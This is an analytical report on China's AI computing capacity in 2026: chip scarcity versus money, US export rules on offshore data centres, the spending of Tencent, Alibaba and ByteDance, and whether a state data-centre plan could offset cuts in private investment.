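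Most of the computing centres that cities have built could not take over the training of leading models, which needs at least 10,000 high-end chips in one place. Xia Lixue, who heads the computing company Infinigence, told 中国证券报 that average utilisation at the country's AI centres is below 60%. This suggests they have a lot of spare capacity, but Xia added that it is spread across more than ten kinds of chip whose software does not work together.

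Fang Lei of Jiuzhang is more hopeful about combining sites. Fang argues that Chinese companies should connect scattered centres because it is hard to build one very large cluster from Chinese chips. In Fang's view, a model developer could buy capacity from several suppliers and use it together over fast links. This might work for jobs that split into fairly separate parts, but not for those in which the chips constantly exchange results.

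The newest state projects are a much better match. If China Mobile filled its three new parks with Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems, which contain 384 AI chips each, ChinaTalk's power estimates imply that the parks would hold an average of about 250,000 chips each. That would be plenty for a large training job, even though Huawei's chips are weaker, but it is unclear whether China Mobile could get that many.

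A state carrier such as China Mobile would also need people who can keep a large training run going, and most engineers with that experience probably work for the companies that train large models. Beijing could avoid this problem by lending to Alibaba or Tencent, or by buying their shares, instead of moving the work to a carrier. That would be quick, but the state would be paying for private companies' computing and would have less control over them than it has over China Mobile.

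### Whether chips are scarcer than money

Tencent's recent spending is good evidence that a chip shortage can limit a company's spending even when it has the money. Its capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned. Lau said the company wanted to buy more AI chips but could not get them for a long time. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Tencent spent more than in all of 2025.

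The later jump in spending shows that Tencent had the money, but not that the shortage was over. Equipment prices were high in 2026, so some of the increase went to higher prices rather than more computing power. Tencent also signed long-term contracts and paid suppliers in advance, which companies often do when they are worried about supply. Tang said in June 2026 that no chipmaker had enough production capacity to meet demand, and that designing its own chips would not ease the shortage for Tencent.

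Chinese factories make far fewer AI chips than the country's developers want. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, even if Huawei improves its chips.

When supply is fixed, more public money mostly changes who gets the chips. Suppose Chinese factories can make a million AI chips next year, and private companies want to buy all of them. If a telecom carrier orders 300,000 for a state project, private companies will get 300,000 fewer, and everyone may pay more. The state can increase supply by financing chip and memory factories, but these take years to build and bring to good yields.

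American rules limit the alternatives. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, began judging applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Even so, deliveries of Nvidia's H200 had not begun by June. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

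Chinese companies responded to earlier restrictions partly by renting chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training models in South-East Asian data centres by November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips for training, but increasingly used Chinese ones for inference.

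ByteDance has tried several ways of getting AI computing power at once. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a large deployment in Malaysia. It also cites a report that ByteDance would spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell them in China.

In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues expected the data-centre capacity that big Chinese companies lease abroad to double from its 2026 level to nearly 4 gigawatts in 2029. This implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026, less than a tenth of the capacity inside China. But overseas sites can offer Nvidia chips that are hard to get in China, and these figures exclude hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

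Two months later, on 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to restrict this route as well, by stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. According to Stan (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world will need a licence if its data centre serves Chinese companies and exceeds a set amount of computing power, and data centres that already have Chinese customers will get 90 days to obtain one.

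The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it calculates with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, less than a tenth of what a large training run needs. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which benefits ByteDance and Alibaba but does not help them train chatbots.

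The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports. How much capacity Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences Washington grants.

Tencent and Alibaba responded to the rule within days. Tencent's Lau said the company would take longer to train its next model and that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Alibaba's Wu said the rule could slow the company's cloud growth to between 30% and 45% in 2027, from 53% in the latest quarter.

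Alibaba may also build less. Its target was more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, not far short of China's entire capacity today. According to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, Wu said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower the target and reduce capital spending somewhat, but that Alibaba was very confident about its long-term cash flow. If that confidence is justified, public money would do little to restore the original target.

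The shortage affects inference much less than training. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company's cloud mostly runs inference, which now needs a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau said computing efficiency was doubling every year, so the same equipment can serve more users. Chinese companies could therefore keep expanding their AI services even as they fall behind in training larger models.

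Alibaba may be able to loosen the limit on training too. Wu said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design business, can already support the training of very large models, and that production should rise sharply in 2027 or 2028. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that domestic chips will make up a growing share of the computing power Alibaba uses. But Alibaba still has to get enough of these chips, and T-Head needs the same scarce manufacturing capacity and memory as other Chinese designers.

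Lack of money can still limit companies that have no large established business to fund their AI work. A start-up with little revenue may be unable to afford chips even when they are available to rent, especially after rents rose by almost half in 2026. The claim that chip supply is the main limit, rather than money, is therefore strongest for training at the largest companies, which do most of the spending.

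### The case for overcapacity

Wang argues that price wars can serve Beijing even as they ruin investors, partly because the surviving companies look for customers abroad when their own market is crowded. Investors often treat low prices and duplicated projects as signs that China is wasting money on AI.

Wang's main precedent is electric cars. Most of the new ventures closed, but the price war left the survivors with costs low enough to compete almost anywhere. In 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. China gained a large export industry even though individual investors did badly.

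Chinese AI models are also spreading quickly abroad. In February 2026 they processed more tokens than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. A month later they accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which anyone can download. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open models bring in users, whose experience helps developers improve the models.

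The comparison with cars has a serious weakness because a downloaded model usually earns its developer nothing. BYD receives money for every car it exports and can use it to build the next factory. Developers can make money from free models indirectly, by selling cloud services or better versions, but China's six leading AI companies still earn only about a tenth as much as two American ones. Wide use may satisfy a government that wants influence and adoption, but it does not by itself pay for more computing.

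Carmakers also had plenty of factories, whereas AI developers are short of advanced chips. A carmaker with an idle production line gains from any extra sale that covers its running costs. An AI company that sells cheap answers abroad may have to divert chips from training. Likewise, when China's developers trained at least 130 similar language models in 2023, they used computing power that stronger teams might have used better.

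Competition probably explains only part of the fall in prices. Wang says the price of using Chinese models fell by more than 90% because of the rush of new developers. But if efficiency doubled every year, as Lau says it does, the cost of an answer would fall by 87.5% in three years even without a price war. Competition would still help by forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers.

It is also unclear whether China needed so many failures to produce its strongest AI companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were already large before the chatbot boom. DeepSeek and Moonshot are better examples of newcomers that succeeded in a crowded market, but they might have done just as well with fewer rivals. Wang acknowledges that the system wastes capital and that AI exports have not reached the scale of electric car exports.

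### If private spending fell by half

A rough calculation shows how much of a sharp fall in private spending the draft 2-trillion-yuan plan could make up for. It uses an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar and these assumptions:

- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would otherwise keep spending $20 billion a quarter, or about 536 billion yuan a year. Alibaba and Tencent alone spent almost that much in the third quarter of 2026.
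- ByteDance would otherwise spend $70 billion, or 469 billion yuan, a year. This is the weakest figure. It comes from a secondary source, Aesop Academy (2026), which adds that ByteDance would pay for most of it from last year's profit of about $50 billion.
- All four companies halve their spending and keep it there for five years.
- The state spends 400 billion yuan a year, all of it in addition to what it would have spent anyway.

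The four companies' combined spending would fall from about 1,005 billion yuan a year to 502 billion. The state's 400 billion a year would fill 80% of the gap and bring the total back to about 90% of its earlier level. The remaining shortfall would total about 500 billion yuan over five years.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. In the second row of the table below, ByteDance's capital spending only matches Alibaba's in the second quarter of 2026, which was 67.8 billion yuan. In the third row, carriers use some of the plan's money for projects they would have built anyway, which is likely since China Mobile already plans to buy 100 billion yuan of AI equipment in 2027. The last row adds a hypothetical penalty for buying mostly Chinese chips and running them less efficiently.

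| Case | Gap (billion yuan a year) | Useful state money | Share of gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 502 | 400 | 80% |
| ByteDance spends as much as Alibaba | 404 | 400 | 99% |
| A quarter of the state money is not new | 502 | 300 | 60% |
| As above, and each yuan buys 30% less usable computing | 502 | 210 | 42% |

Scaling requires spending to grow, and even the 99% case would only keep it roughly level. American companies set aside about $725 billion for AI in 2026, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). Under the main assumptions, the four Chinese companies' spending would start at about a fifth of that. After the private cuts and with the state plan added, Chinese spending would be slightly less than a fifth of the American total, even if American spending stopped growing.

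The cause of the fall would matter as much as its size. If Alibaba and ByteDance ran short of cash because their shopping and advertising businesses did badly, the carriers could buy the chips they left on the market, and state money could replace a large part of the lost investment. If the two companies spent less because they could not get chips, the carriers would face the same shortage, and state money would make very little difference.

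The companies might also cut back because AI was earning too little to justify the cost. They would then be unlikely to rent the carriers' new capacity at full price, so the carriers would have to rent it out below cost. Even China Mobile could comfortably afford that for only a few years.
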